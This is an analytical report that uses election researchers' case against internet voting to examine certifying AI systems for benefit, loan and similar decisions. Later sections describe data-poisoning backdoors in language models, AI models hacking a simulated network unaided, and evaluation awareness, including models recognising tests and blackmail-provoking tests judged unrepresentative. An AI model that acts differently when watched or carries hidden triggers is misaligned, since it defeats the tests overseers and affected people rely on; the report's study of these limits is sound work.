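# What the case against internet voting teaches about certifying high-stakes AI systems

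## Internet voting, certification and the argument in outline

Internet voting means returning a marked ballot over the internet, with no paper ballot that the voter has checked. Several governments allow it, mostly for soldiers and citizens abroad. Computer security researchers have argued against it for more than two decades. They worry that hackers might break in, but they object more fundamentally that nobody could show after the election whether the software had recorded and counted the votes correctly.

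A similar doubt applies to artificial intelligence. Public agencies, lenders, hospitals and courts use AI systems in consequential decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's liberty, health, income, work or housing. Examples include decisions about benefits, loans, diagnoses and bail. Someone has to judge whether such a system is good enough, usually before it goes into use, and other people bear the consequences. The case against internet voting is a detailed argument that no such judgment can be enough for one kind of system. How much of that argument applies to AI depends on which of its premises hold for AI systems.

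### What counts as internet voting

*Going from bad to worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2021) sorts voting systems by whether people vote in person or remotely and by whether there is a paper ballot the voter can check.

| | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Paper ballot the voter can check | Voting at a polling place | Mail-in ballots |
| No such paper ballot | Machines that record votes only electronically | Internet, mobile and blockchain voting |

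Park and colleagues prefer systems with paper ballots (the top row) to those without (the bottom row) because paper makes a system software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. They prefer voting in person (the left column) to voting remotely (the right column) because a polling booth keeps other people out, whereas at home a vote buyer or a bully can look over the voter's shoulder. Mail-in voting has paper but no booth, and they accept it for people who cannot get to a polling place. Internet voting has neither, and they reject it for political elections, though not necessarily for the board of a professional society.

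The preference for the booth comes from ballot secrecy, the rule that nobody can link a vote to a voter, even with the voter's help. If a voter could prove how she voted, she could sell her vote, or her employer could demand to see the proof.

The *Internet Voting FAQ* from Verified Voting, an American group that campaigns for auditable elections, defines internet voting to include ballots returned by fax, email or web portal as well as by smartphone app. An election office may print such a ballot when it arrives, but the voter never sees the printout and so cannot confirm that it is correct. Downloading a blank ballot, marking it on paper and mailing it back is not internet voting.

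Verified Voting's *Internet Voting* lists 33 of the 50 American states as accepting some ballots electronically. The option is mainly for military and overseas voters. A dozen states extend it to some voters with disabilities, and Texas has a provision for people on space flights. Michigan joined these states recently, when it opened an online portal for military voters serving away from home (Votebeat, 2025). Estonia and Switzerland also let citizens vote online in public elections.

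### What certification is

Certification is a formal finding, usually made before use, that a system meets a stated standard. Somebody has to write the standard, a laboratory has to test the system against it, and an authority has to accept the results. For American voting equipment, the Help America Vote Act of 2002 makes the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, responsible for accrediting the laboratories and certifying the systems. The EAC (2025) explained this role when it announced the first system to meet its newest standard. It said the laboratory's work can include reading the documentation and source code, running electrical and environmental tests, and trying out the whole system together.

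On 26 June 2026, the EAC certified Verity Vanguard 1.1, a paper-based voting system that the laboratory SLI Compliance had tested against version 2.0 of the federal guidelines. The EAC's *Certificate of Conformance Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) lists the components that the certification covers. The US Food and Drug Administration made a comparable decision about AI when it cleared a fully autonomous system that detects diabetic eye disease in images from a handheld camera. The clearance followed two prospective studies in which the system's sensitivity was 92 to 93% and its specificity 89 to 94%, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*.

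EAC certification means that one version of a voting system, in one configuration, passed a particular set of tests. The EAC says that certification is not a warranty, a substitute for state or local testing, or a determination that the system is ready for use in an election. Determining whether the system counted votes correctly in a particular county's election requires evidence from that election.

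Internet voting lacks even the more modest finding. Verified Voting reports that there are no federal standards, testing or certification procedures for it, although by the EAC's count, laws or formal rules in nearly 93% of the states and territories require voting systems to be tested and certified. Some requirements for AI have also yet to take effect. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

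### The statement of January 2026

Twenty-one computer scientists who specialise in election security published a joint statement, *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, through Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) on 16 January 2026. Most of them hold or have held posts at American universities. They include Andrew Appel of Princeton, Ronald Rivest of MIT, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and the security writer Bruce Schneier.

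They were responding to a product announcement. Bradley Tusk's Mobile Voting Foundation, which promotes voting by smartphone, had hired the company Free and Fair to develop software called VoteSecure. In a press release of 14 November 2025, the foundation said that secure and verifiable mobile voting was “within reach”. A month later, Appel replied in Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) that it was not. He restated the long-standing problem that malware on a phone can change a vote before sending it while still displaying the voter's choice.

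Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free and Fair replied that they and their critics shared many goals and differed mainly in their “assumptions about what is achievable” when people vote unsupervised. The signatories took this as a concession that the criticisms were accurate and that the developers knew no way to do better. They also pointed to another flaw, described by Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira three days before the statement appeared, that would let an attacker steal votes.

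The signatories conclude that, for internet voting in general, “there is no known or foreseeable technology that can make it secure”. Malicious software can change votes on the voter's device, on the server, or at the county office where some systems print the ballots for scanning. The signatories grant that paper is not perfectly secure either, but they argue that a single attacker anywhere in the world could alter a very large number of internet ballots at once, whereas people who try large-scale absentee fraud on paper are typically caught and convicted. The claim about paper fraud has a weakness, since it can draw only on frauds that somebody discovered. The claim that one attacker could alter many internet ballots does not depend on it.

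Internet voting still has advocates. In *Mail-in ballots are still under attack*, Nix (2026) argued in August that recent advances make it safe to offer mobile voting to many more voters and cities, and pointed out that millions of Americans already bank on their phones. A month earlier, the campaign group Free Speech For People (2026) had objected that VoteSecure is a cryptographic protocol that a vendor would still have to build into a voting app. If so, any assurance about VoteSecure covers only that component, and an election office would need evidence about the whole system.

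### Twenty-five years of the same advice

The position dates from the turn of the century and has hardened since. In December 1999 President Clinton asked the National Science Foundation to look into online voting. In October 2000 the foundation sponsored a workshop for 35 invited election officials, social scientists, and specialists in internet security and voter fraud. The Internet Policy Institute's *Report of the National Workshop on Internet Voting* (2001) treated internet voting from a polling place as a manageable risk, because officials would control the machines and the room. It considered kiosks in libraries or shopping malls more difficult but feasible in principle. It concluded that remote voting from home or work should stay out of public elections “until substantial technical and social science issues are addressed”. A footnote allowed case-by-case exceptions for military and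 government employees overseas and their dependents, and internet voting in the United States has since developed largely under those exceptions.

*Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by a committee of the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, contains no such exception. The committee recommended against returning marked ballots over the internet now, or in the future without “very robust guarantees of security and verifiability”. It did not object to sending blank ballots to voters online, provided that officials protect voters' privacy and the integrity of the ballot.

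The advice moved from "not yet" in 2001 to "not foreseeably" in 2026. The 2026 signatories leave room for a future system that survives scientific scrutiny, so their claim is about the state of technology and could in principle stop being true. The three documents are also less independent of one another than their dates suggest. Rivest took part in the workshop, sat on the National Academies committee, signed the 2026 statement and co-wrote the paper behind the table above. David Jefferson and Barbara Simons were at the workshop and signed in 2026. Specialists have held a steady view for a long time, but counting reports and signatures adds little support for that view, which has to be judged on the reasons given.

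### The case in seven premises

None of these documents presents the case as a numbered argument. Put together from all of them, it comes to this:

1. One fault can change many votes. A remote programmer who changes a line of code could in principle alter millions of electronic ballots in milliseconds, as Park and colleagues put it, while anyone who wants to alter millions of paper ballots has to get at them physically and handle them one by one.

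2. Testing cannot show that the software is right. Beneath a voting application lie an operating system, a bootloader, several kinds of firmware and the processor's own microcode. The National Academies committee points out that an attacker who controls any of these layers can substitute fraudulent vote-counting software at the moment when the genuine program should run. Inspectors who looked at the genuine program beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

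3. No independent record exists. An independent record is evidence of the voters' choices that the system under scrutiny did not produce and cannot alter. Paper ballots that voters have checked are the model case. With internet voting, officials hold only what the software delivered to them.

4. Cryptography does not supply the missing evidence. End-to-end verifiable voting uses encryption to let voters check that the system recorded their votes, and to let anyone check the count. The signatories of the Princeton CITP statement object that voters must do their checking with another app, which malware can also infect, and that only a tiny fraction will take the trouble. The National Academies committee thinks such methods are probably necessary for secure internet voting but finds them insufficient “even in theory”.

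5. Secrecy prevents reconstruction afterwards. A bank can go through a disputed account with its customer line by line. An election office that respects ballot secrecy cannot look up a voter's ballot and ask whether it is right, and voters do not generally learn whether the system processed their votes correctly.

6. Nobody can prove or correct a detected error. Suppose that some voters do catch the system cheating. They have no way to demonstrate it to officials, and officials cannot cancel an election on the unsupported word of a few people. Dishonest voters could make the same complaint about a system that worked.

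7. Failure is intolerable and a safer method exists. Merchants, banks and insurers absorb the cost of online fraud because it pays them to. No insurer can restore a stolen election, Park and colleagues argue, and paper ballots, including mailed ones, are available at much lower risk.

The central objection to internet voting is that it leaves no record that people can count by hand. Doubt about testing would, on its own, rule out far more than internet voting. It would also rule out ballot scanners, which run on software with the same underlying layers. The researchers accept scanners because people can take the paper out of the box afterwards and count it themselves. The claims about cryptography, secrecy and proof each rule out a different way of managing without such a record. The scale of internet voting and the consequences of failure explain why the missing record matters so much.

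A voting system that let voters prove to officials that the software had recorded their votes wrongly, without also letting them prove to a vote buyer how they voted, would be a much more serious objection to this argument than the comparison with banking. That comparison alone is easy to answer, because banks can reconstruct a transaction and refund it.

The computer scientists quoted here are writing about elections and do not apply their argument to AI. The following sections test whether each of its premises holds for AI.

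### An invented benefits agency

The example used throughout this report is invented. An agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 disability-benefit claims a year, or about 400 every working day. A claimant sends in a form and medical records. The system applies the agency's eligibility rules to them and grants or refuses the benefit, and the agency sends a letter with the result. Before the agency began using the system, a laboratory tested it on old claims and an authority certified that version against a written standard.

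The agency is in some ways like an election office that accepts votes online. The same software handles every claim, so a single fault can affect all of them, and a claimant who is refused cannot see how the software processed the claim. But the agency can correct mistakes more easily because it knows every claimant's name, can keep the file, and can reopen a decision the next year and pay what it owes. However, two competent doctors may read the same medical file and disagree about whether the claimant can work. Election offices mostly avoid this problem because the correct reading of a vote is whatever the voter chose.

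## One fault, many wrong results: the problem of scale

The first premise, that a single attacker or a single error can alter a very large number of votes, is about how effort grows with the number of votes changed. Someone who wants to change 10,000 paper ballots must get at ten times as many pieces of paper as someone changing 1,000. That probably takes more helpers in more places, and each helper adds to the risk of getting caught. Someone who controls software that every vote passes through does the difficult part once, and then changing 10,000 votes takes hardly more work than changing 1,000.

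The Princeton CITP statement adds that a very small number of people could do this “without detection”, which is a separate problem from scale. A fault that visibly spoiled every ballot would be serious, but the election office would know and could hold the vote again. A fault that changes many votes while everything looks normal is worse, because the wrong candidate takes office. Park and colleagues make both points, describing attacks on online voting as larger in scale and harder to detect than attacks on paper ballots.

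### Where an internet ballot can be altered

An internet voting system can be attacked at the voter's device, the server or the county election office, and the number of votes a fault can affect depends on where it is. Malicious software on the server can change every vote that arrives there, while on a county's computer it can change that county's votes.

Malware on a voter's phone can change only the votes cast from that phone, so an attacker has to infect many phones. Often somebody has already done so, and criminals sometimes rent out networks of infected devices. In *Security Analysis of the Democracy Live Online Voting System*, Specter and Halderman mention a network of more than nine million infected PCs that Microsoft took down in 2020.

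Appel pointed out that in smartphone voting, software can change the ballot after the voter reviews it and before the device sends it. Most internet voting systems share this weakness. Encryption does not prevent the change, because it protects whatever ballot the software submits, including a false one. A voter who marks a paper ballot by hand does not have this problem, because the sheet she checks is the one that goes into the box.

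### What examiners found in five systems

Security researchers have examined several internet voting systems that governments used or were about to use. Two of these systems were running at the time. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how they accepted a public invitation to attack a mock election. In *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) describe how they examined an Australian system without an invitation during a state election.

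Three other teams attacked only copies of the voting systems, since attacking a real election would have been illegal or unethical. Halderman, Hursti and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, rebuilt Estonia's system in a laboratory after four of them watched an election there as accredited observers. The peer-reviewed version, by Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues (2014), appeared under the same title six months later. Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, in *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, reverse-engineered Voatz, a phone app that West Virginia used in the 2018 midterm elections. Specter and Halderman also reverse-engineered OmniBallot, a web platform made by Democracy Live.

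| System | Examiners | What they had access to | What they found an attacker could do | When officials noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C., 2010 | Wolchok and colleagues | A public mock election and the published source code | Change every vote and reveal almost every secret ballot | About 36 hours after the attack ended, because of a clue the team had left |
| Estonia, 2013–14 | Halderman and colleagues | A real election, as observers, and a laboratory copy for the attacks | Change votes on voters' computers and on the counting server | No live attack to notice |
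| New South Wales iVote, 2015 | Halderman and Teague | The public parts of a live system, and its practice site for the attack | Change votes and reveal them | Apparently not before the examiners reported the flaw, on the fifth day of voting |
| Voatz, 2020 | Specter and colleagues | The Android app, connected to a server they wrote themselves | Alter, block or reveal a vote | No live attack to notice |
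| OmniBallot, 2020 | Specter and Halderman | The software that runs in the voter's browser, with a stand-in server | Change votes through the voter's device, the vendor or its suppliers | No live attack to notice |

The Washington case shows how small the fault can be. In one line of code, the programmers had used double quotation marks where single ones would have been safe. Within 48 hours of the launch, the mistake had given Wolchok and colleagues almost complete control of the election server. They replaced every existing ballot, arranged for later ones to be replaced too, and then edited the server's logs to hide what they had done.

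They also set the confirmation page to play the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials found out about the attack when somebody on a mailing list asked what the tune was, and later confirmed that they could not see the attack in their intrusion detection logs. It took 36 hours for people to notice the music, and a quieter attacker could have stayed hidden for much longer. The trial was due to end three days before real voters could start using the system. The District dropped its plan to accept ballots online in that November's election.

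In New South Wales, the weak point was a tool for gathering visitor statistics, which the voting page loaded from another company's server. When Halderman and Teague ran a standard security test, the main voting server passed, but the other company's server failed badly. An attacker who exploited that weakness could change a vote before the voter's browser encrypted it. The electoral commission had ordered several security studies before the vote, and officials said publicly that the vote could not be tampered with.

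Halderman and Teague put the cost of the attack at about $100 in computing for each 12 hours, however many voters the attacker intercepted. At that rate, attacking throughout the five days the flaw was open would have cost about $1,000. Voters cast about 66,000 votes in that time, and the last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

Estonia's electoral authorities maintained that online voting was as reliable and secure as traditional voting. In the official videos of preparations for the 2013 election, Halderman and colleagues noticed that staff had prepared the voting program on a PC with shortcuts to a gambling site and a file-sharing program. All 133,808 people who voted online in that election had to use that program, so an infection on that PC could have spread to all their computers.

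In the laboratory, the team changed votes on a voter's computer despite the national identity card and the phone app that Estonians can use to check their vote. They also changed votes on the counting server. That server never connects to a network, but malicious software could already be on it when the official preparations began.

Voatz advertised that it stored votes on a blockchain, a shared record that is supposed to be impossible to alter. Specter and colleagues could not see the company's servers, so they assumed in its favor that the record was secure and complete. Even then, the company's server could change a vote before it reached the blockchain. Specter and colleagues report that West Virginia and one county in Washington State stopped using Voatz for the 2020 primaries because of this work.

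Democracy Live's OmniBallot ran code from Amazon, Google and Cloudflare in the voter's browser, so a dishonest employee or an intruder at any of the four companies could have changed votes. Delaware offered online voting through OmniBallot in its 2020 presidential primary to anyone who was sick, quarantining or social distancing, which included practically everyone in the state. Delaware and New Jersey stopped using it for online voting after Specter and Halderman reported their findings, but some other places kept it.

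These studies are good evidence that one fault can affect every vote that passes through the faulty part, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens. None of them found an altered vote in a real election, and only two address how quickly officials would notice an attack. They also come from a small group of researchers. Halderman or Specter worked on each of the five, and both signed the 2026 statement. A study that looked for flaws and found none would probably have attracted less attention.

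A reader commenting on the 2026 statement raised the most obvious counterexample, Estonia. One of the signatories replied that Estonia has a lot of experience withstanding Russian cyberattacks, but that past success does not guarantee future success. That is true of any system, including paper. The better reply is that the premise concerns what a fault could do if one existed, and a run of elections without a known theft does not change that.

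### One model, many decision-makers

In May 2020, Specter and Halderman found OmniBallot sites for seven states and 98 smaller jurisdictions. Only six of the sites let voters return ballots online, while most of the rest delivered blank ballots for voters to print. Each jurisdiction was responsible for its own elections, but a fault in the code they shared could have affected many of them at once.

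AI in consequential decisions has the same structure. Lenders, hospitals and benefits agencies seldom build a model from scratch. They buy a system from a vendor, which may have built it on a model that many other vendors use. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. It makes errors correlated, meaning the system tends to be wrong about the same kinds of case everywhere it is used. Election researchers do not discuss this. The argument below applies their premise to AI, with invented numbers.

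Suppose first that 50 human examiners decide the benefits agency's 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 each. Each examiner has a 4% chance, independently of the others, of making a particular mistake, such as ignoring hospital records more than a year old. An examiner who makes this mistake wrongly refuses 5% of claims, or 100 people a year. On average two of the 50 will make it, causing 200 wrongful refusals a year. The chance of more than 500 wrongful refusals is below 2%.

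Now suppose one AI system decides all the claims and also has a 4% chance of containing this mistake. The average is still 200 wrongful refusals a year, but there is a 96% chance that nobody is wrongly refused for this reason and a 4% chance that 5,000 people are. An agency that looked only at the average would see no difference between the examiners and the system.

The agency would also lose a way of noticing the mistake. If two examiners out of 50 refuse many more claims than their colleagues, a supervisor who compares the figures can ask why. If one system decides every claim, the supervisor has no other examiners' figures to compare with the system's.

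Human examiners' errors are less independent than this example implies, however. Examiners work from the same manual and attend the same training, so if the manual is wrong, those who follow it will all make the same mistake. Large bureaucracies had correlated errors long before AI, but a shared model makes the correlation more complete, because an agency with a bad manual usually has a few examiners who ignore it.

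A shared model can also be corrected for everyone at once. The New South Wales commission closed the hole in iVote for every later voter within a day of the report. Teaching 50 examiners to read old hospital records properly would take longer. But the repair did not protect the 66,000 votes already cast, and correcting a model does not by itself correct the decisions it has already made.

Correlation between errors matters even more when a person can apply to several organisations. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten people who would have repaid a loan. If their mistakes are independent, only one such person in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five use the same model with the same threshold, one in ten is refused by all of them. Researchers use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get the same bad result from every organisation. Real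 lenders fall between these two cases, because lenders that share a model may adapt it in different ways, and lenders with different models often rely on similar data about an applicant.

Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a certifier who examined the lenders one at a time would rate them the same whether or not they shared a model. To find the problem, somebody would have to know which organisations use which model and compare their decisions about the same people. Voting equipment certification, described in the previous section, also covers one version of one system. That makes sense for elections, because a voter cannot take her ballot to another county if hers miscounts it.

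A shared model can also spread a deliberate fault. In data poisoning, an attacker slips doctored examples into a model's training data. This may create a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or pattern, then does what the attacker wants. Every product built on a poisoned base model could inherit the backdoor, much as the statistics tool in New South Wales exposed voters even though it played no part in handling their votes.

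AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worked on this with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In October 2025 it said the results suggested such attacks “may be easier than previously believed”. This finding concerns how feasible poisoning is, and it does not show that anyone has poisoned a model that decides benefit claims or loans. A backdoor also affects only the cases that contain its trigger. To change thousands of decisions, an attacker would need a trigger that appears in thousands of files, such as the name of a large hospital.

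### Does the argument need an attacker?

The obvious objection to applying this premise to AI is that hardly anyone would want to attack most AI decisions. It is hard to imagine, for example, a foreign intelligence service trying to get disability claims refused. Park and colleagues stress that elections, by contrast, attract hostile governments that want to change the outcome or undermine confidence in it, so an ordinary voter may face the most capable attackers in the world.

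For the invented agency, the objection is largely right about motive. The people most likely to attack it are fraudsters who want their own claims approved. They would cost the agency money, but they would have no reason to make it refuse thousands of honest claimants. If they clumsily tried to get thousands of false claims approved, the losses would show up in the budget.

The objection is weaker if it assumes that only a government could afford a serious attack, because AI has made capable attacks cheap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50. However, the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

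A better answer doesn't depend on attackers. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) asks whether an adversary who could secretly replace any of the software in a voting system could change the result without anyone being able to tell. More realistically, he explains, this adversary is “an abstraction of the limitations of the software development process” and of testing. Anyone judging a voting system should presume that the programmers made errors that nobody caught before the election, and even two transposed characters can be enough to change the result.

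On this reading, imagining an attacker is a way of asking what the worst undetected mistake could do. The same question applies to the benefits agency. Claimants with old hospital records could lose their benefits because the developers overlooked them, even if nobody intended it.

The Washington case partly supports Rivest. The wrong quotation marks were an honest mistake, and they would have been in the system whether or not anyone had looked for them. But they changed no votes until Wolchok and colleagues exploited them, choosing which votes to change and covering their tracks. When a program miscounts by accident, nobody is choosing which votes to change or hiding the errors. The program may well take votes from all the candidates, so that some of the errors cancel out, or it may produce totals so strange that somebody investigates. Rivest's reply shows that undetected mistakes belong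 in the argument, but not that they are as dangerous to an election as a competent attacker.

The difference between accident and attack is smaller in AI decisions than in voting. A model's mistakes often follow a pattern, because some kinds of people are rare or badly described in the data it learned from. If the agency's system misreads the files of people with an uncommon disease, the mistakes all fall on those people, and errors in other claimants' favor do not make up for the harm. These mistakes can go unnoticed even if nobody hides them, because a wrongful refusal looks the same as a justified one until someone reviews the file.

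The harm from scale also differs between elections and benefit decisions. Altered votes change an election result only if there are enough of them to overcome the margin. In New South Wales, a few thousand votes could have decided who got the last seat, but the same number would have changed nothing in a landslide. Benefit decisions have no such threshold. Each wrongful refusal harms the claimant, whatever happens to other claims, so the total harm grows with every error. A fault too small to change an election result could still leave hundreds of people without an income, though it would not overturn the agency's correct decisions about everyone else.

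Harm also builds up more slowly at the agency. iVote took in roughly 13,000 votes a day while the flaw was open, and the election was over within two weeks. The agency decides 400 claims a day, so a mistake that affects 5% of them produces 20 wrongful refusals every working day. The agency would have 200 decisions to put right if somebody noticed after ten working days, and 5,000 if nobody noticed for a year.

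## Why testing before use cannot settle the matter

The best time to find such a mistake is before the agency decides its first claim. Certification is supposed to make that possible, but the second premise of the case against internet voting is that it can't. Rivest grants that a voting program may well be correct, but argues that nobody can confirm this or prove it to others once the program is as complex as voting software tends to be. The software has to keep votes secret, resist attack and count accurately, and these requirements conflict.

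### Reading the code and running it

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains to lawyers why neither reading a program nor running it is enough for an examiner.

Mistakes in code can go unnoticed even when many people read it. Heartbleed was a common kind of programming mistake in open-source software, and it put most internet users at risk. Although anyone could read the code, the mistake got through the project's review and went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding mistakes of that type also missed it, because it looked slightly different from the ones their makers had in mind. A fault that a programmer hides on purpose is even more likely to be missed. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes.

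Running a program shows what it does, but only for the inputs tested. Suppose the benefits agency's form had just 100 yes-or-no questions and no medical records attached. There would be about 10³⁰ ways to fill it in, and a computer testing a million of them every second would need about 40,000 trillion years to try them all.

Testers can save a lot of work by combining code review with test runs. If the code shows that a program treats all savings above a limit alike, one test above the limit covers every such case. This works well for rules that a programmer wrote as explicit conditions. In a learned model, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the source code shows only the method of learning. The model learned its rule for deciding claims from data, so a tester who reads the code can seldom tell which claims the model will treat alike.

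No one can build a machine that does all the checking, either. If some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. This is Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. If a checker could always tell whether a program counts votes correctly, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then counts the votes correctly, because the new program produces a correct count only if P stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can tell whether a program stops for every program.

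This theorem rules out a universal checker, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is correct, especially if its programmers designed it with that in mind. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size, because such a network always finishes running and has a finite number of possible inputs. The obstacle for the agency's system is that it has too many possible inputs to test them all.

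A program can be compromised even if its source code is perfect, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions. Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. An inspector might have spotted this trick in the compiler's source code, so he made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both tricks whenever anybody compiled a new version. He could then delete the tricks from the source code. The secret password would keep working, but anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. David A. Wheeler later developed a defense, which is to compile the suspect compiler with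 an unrelated one and compare the results. It works if the unrelated compiler does not contain the same tricks, which the inspector has to take on trust.

### Approved systems that failed

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a Top-to-Bottom Review of voting systems that federal and state authorities had already approved. Teams led by University of California computer scientists spent some weeks examining equipment from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, with access to the source code. They found serious security flaws in all three systems. In Diebold's, malicious software on one voting machine could spread to the county's central computer and from there to other machines. Bowen withdrew the approvals and then restored them with strict conditions.

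Manufacturers and some election officials complained that the teams had access no real attacker would get. That is a fair point about how likely an attack was, but it does not explain why the earlier examinations missed the flaws.

Defenders of certification could blame weak standards less convincingly in Switzerland than in the United States of the time. Swiss rules for the most ambitious online systems required a mathematical proof that the voting protocol was verifiable. Swiss Post offered the cantons sVote, a system made by the Spanish company Scytl. One version had been certified and was in use in four cantons. In early 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new version, which was meant to let anyone check the count.

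In sVote, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must also prove that it passes on the same votes it received. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) identified a flaw in these proofs. The proofs relied on commitments, which are published cryptographic values that fix data in advance without revealing it. These commitments had a trapdoor, meaning that someone who knew certain secret values could change the data afterwards and still match what was published. An authority with those values could alter votes and produce a proof that passed verification.

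Haines, Lewis and colleagues later showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* that voters' checks on their own votes could also fail, including in the certified version. Scytl soon confirmed the first flaws. According to Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, New South Wales, which used a related system, had to install an emergency patch mid-election, and Swiss Post suspended its service.

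Haines and colleagues traced the failures to mistakes in implementing the cryptography, which a proof about the protocol's design could not have caught. Publishing the code helped, since outsiders found the trapdoor within weeks. But they could not show that they had found every flaw, and a country that publishes its code depends on capable people choosing to read it.

Similar failures have happened outside elections. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug let it give patients unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths. We cannot estimate from these cases how often certification misses a serious fault, because we hear only about the faults that somebody eventually finds.

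### Testing on election day

Officials can also test voting machines during the election. In parallel testing, they take a few randomly chosen machines out of service, cast a scripted set of votes on them throughout the day, and compare the totals with the script. This would catch software that behaves properly until a particular date. If an attacker has rigged 100 of a state's 1,000 machines and officials test 20, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one rigged machine.

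That figure is only useful if a rigged machine also cheats during testing. Rivest objects that voters could signal to malicious software that the election is real. An accomplice might, for example, tap one corner of the screen five times, and the software would cheat only on machines that had received the signal. Testers who followed their script would never send it. The software might also detect a test because the votes were arriving at suspiciously regular intervals. Officials would also have to test very thoroughly at every election, which Rivest thinks is unrealistic. With internet voting, they also couldn't take voters' own phones out of service to test them.

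Software that detects tests has fooled regulators before. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and reduced them on the road. The cars passed for years before American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015.

### AI systems that recognise tests

AI researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models. They assembled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

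The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already found that larger models were better at recognizing evaluations than smaller ones.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a model notices a test on its own. Some models mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of experiments. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

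A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple measurement of internal activity could distinguish test questions from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet no model showed signs of awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers. The internal difference may partly reflect style, since test questions don't read like ordinary conversation. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's internal measurements of Claude Mythos Preview suggested that it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests.

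It matters for certification whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest. But Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests that tried to provoke blackmail and other extreme behavior in Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said that the model had often recognized the tests and that it did not think the results showed what the model would do in a real situation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for the same reason.

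In one respect this is worse than the problem Rivest described. Somebody has to write malicious voting software and include a way for it to recognise tests, but a language model can recognise them without anyone building that in. Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction even in models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

How much this matters to the benefits agency depends on the kind of AI it uses. A simple statistical model that turns a file into a score is unlikely to behave differently because it is being tested. A general-purpose language model might, and the old dates on the claims in the laboratory's tests would give it clues that it is being tested.

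### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the system can't recognise tests and the laboratory finds no failures. If the system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

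After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000. For the agency, that would mean at most about 100 wrong decisions a year, which may well be fewer than human examiners make. Testing can realistically support a claim like that.

The laboratory would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. That is as many claims as the agency receives in 30 years, and experts would have to establish the right answer to each one. If that took an hour per claim, 50 reviewers working 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years.

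Elections are harder still, because if the danger is that software changes the result, each election counts as a single test. Estonia held 15 elections with online voting between 2005 and 2025. Without an independent record, nobody can show that all 15 results were right, and even if somebody could, the rule would only put the failure rate below about 20%.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent of one another. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says its suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. A tester may learn little more from a thousand variants of three scenarios than from three tests.

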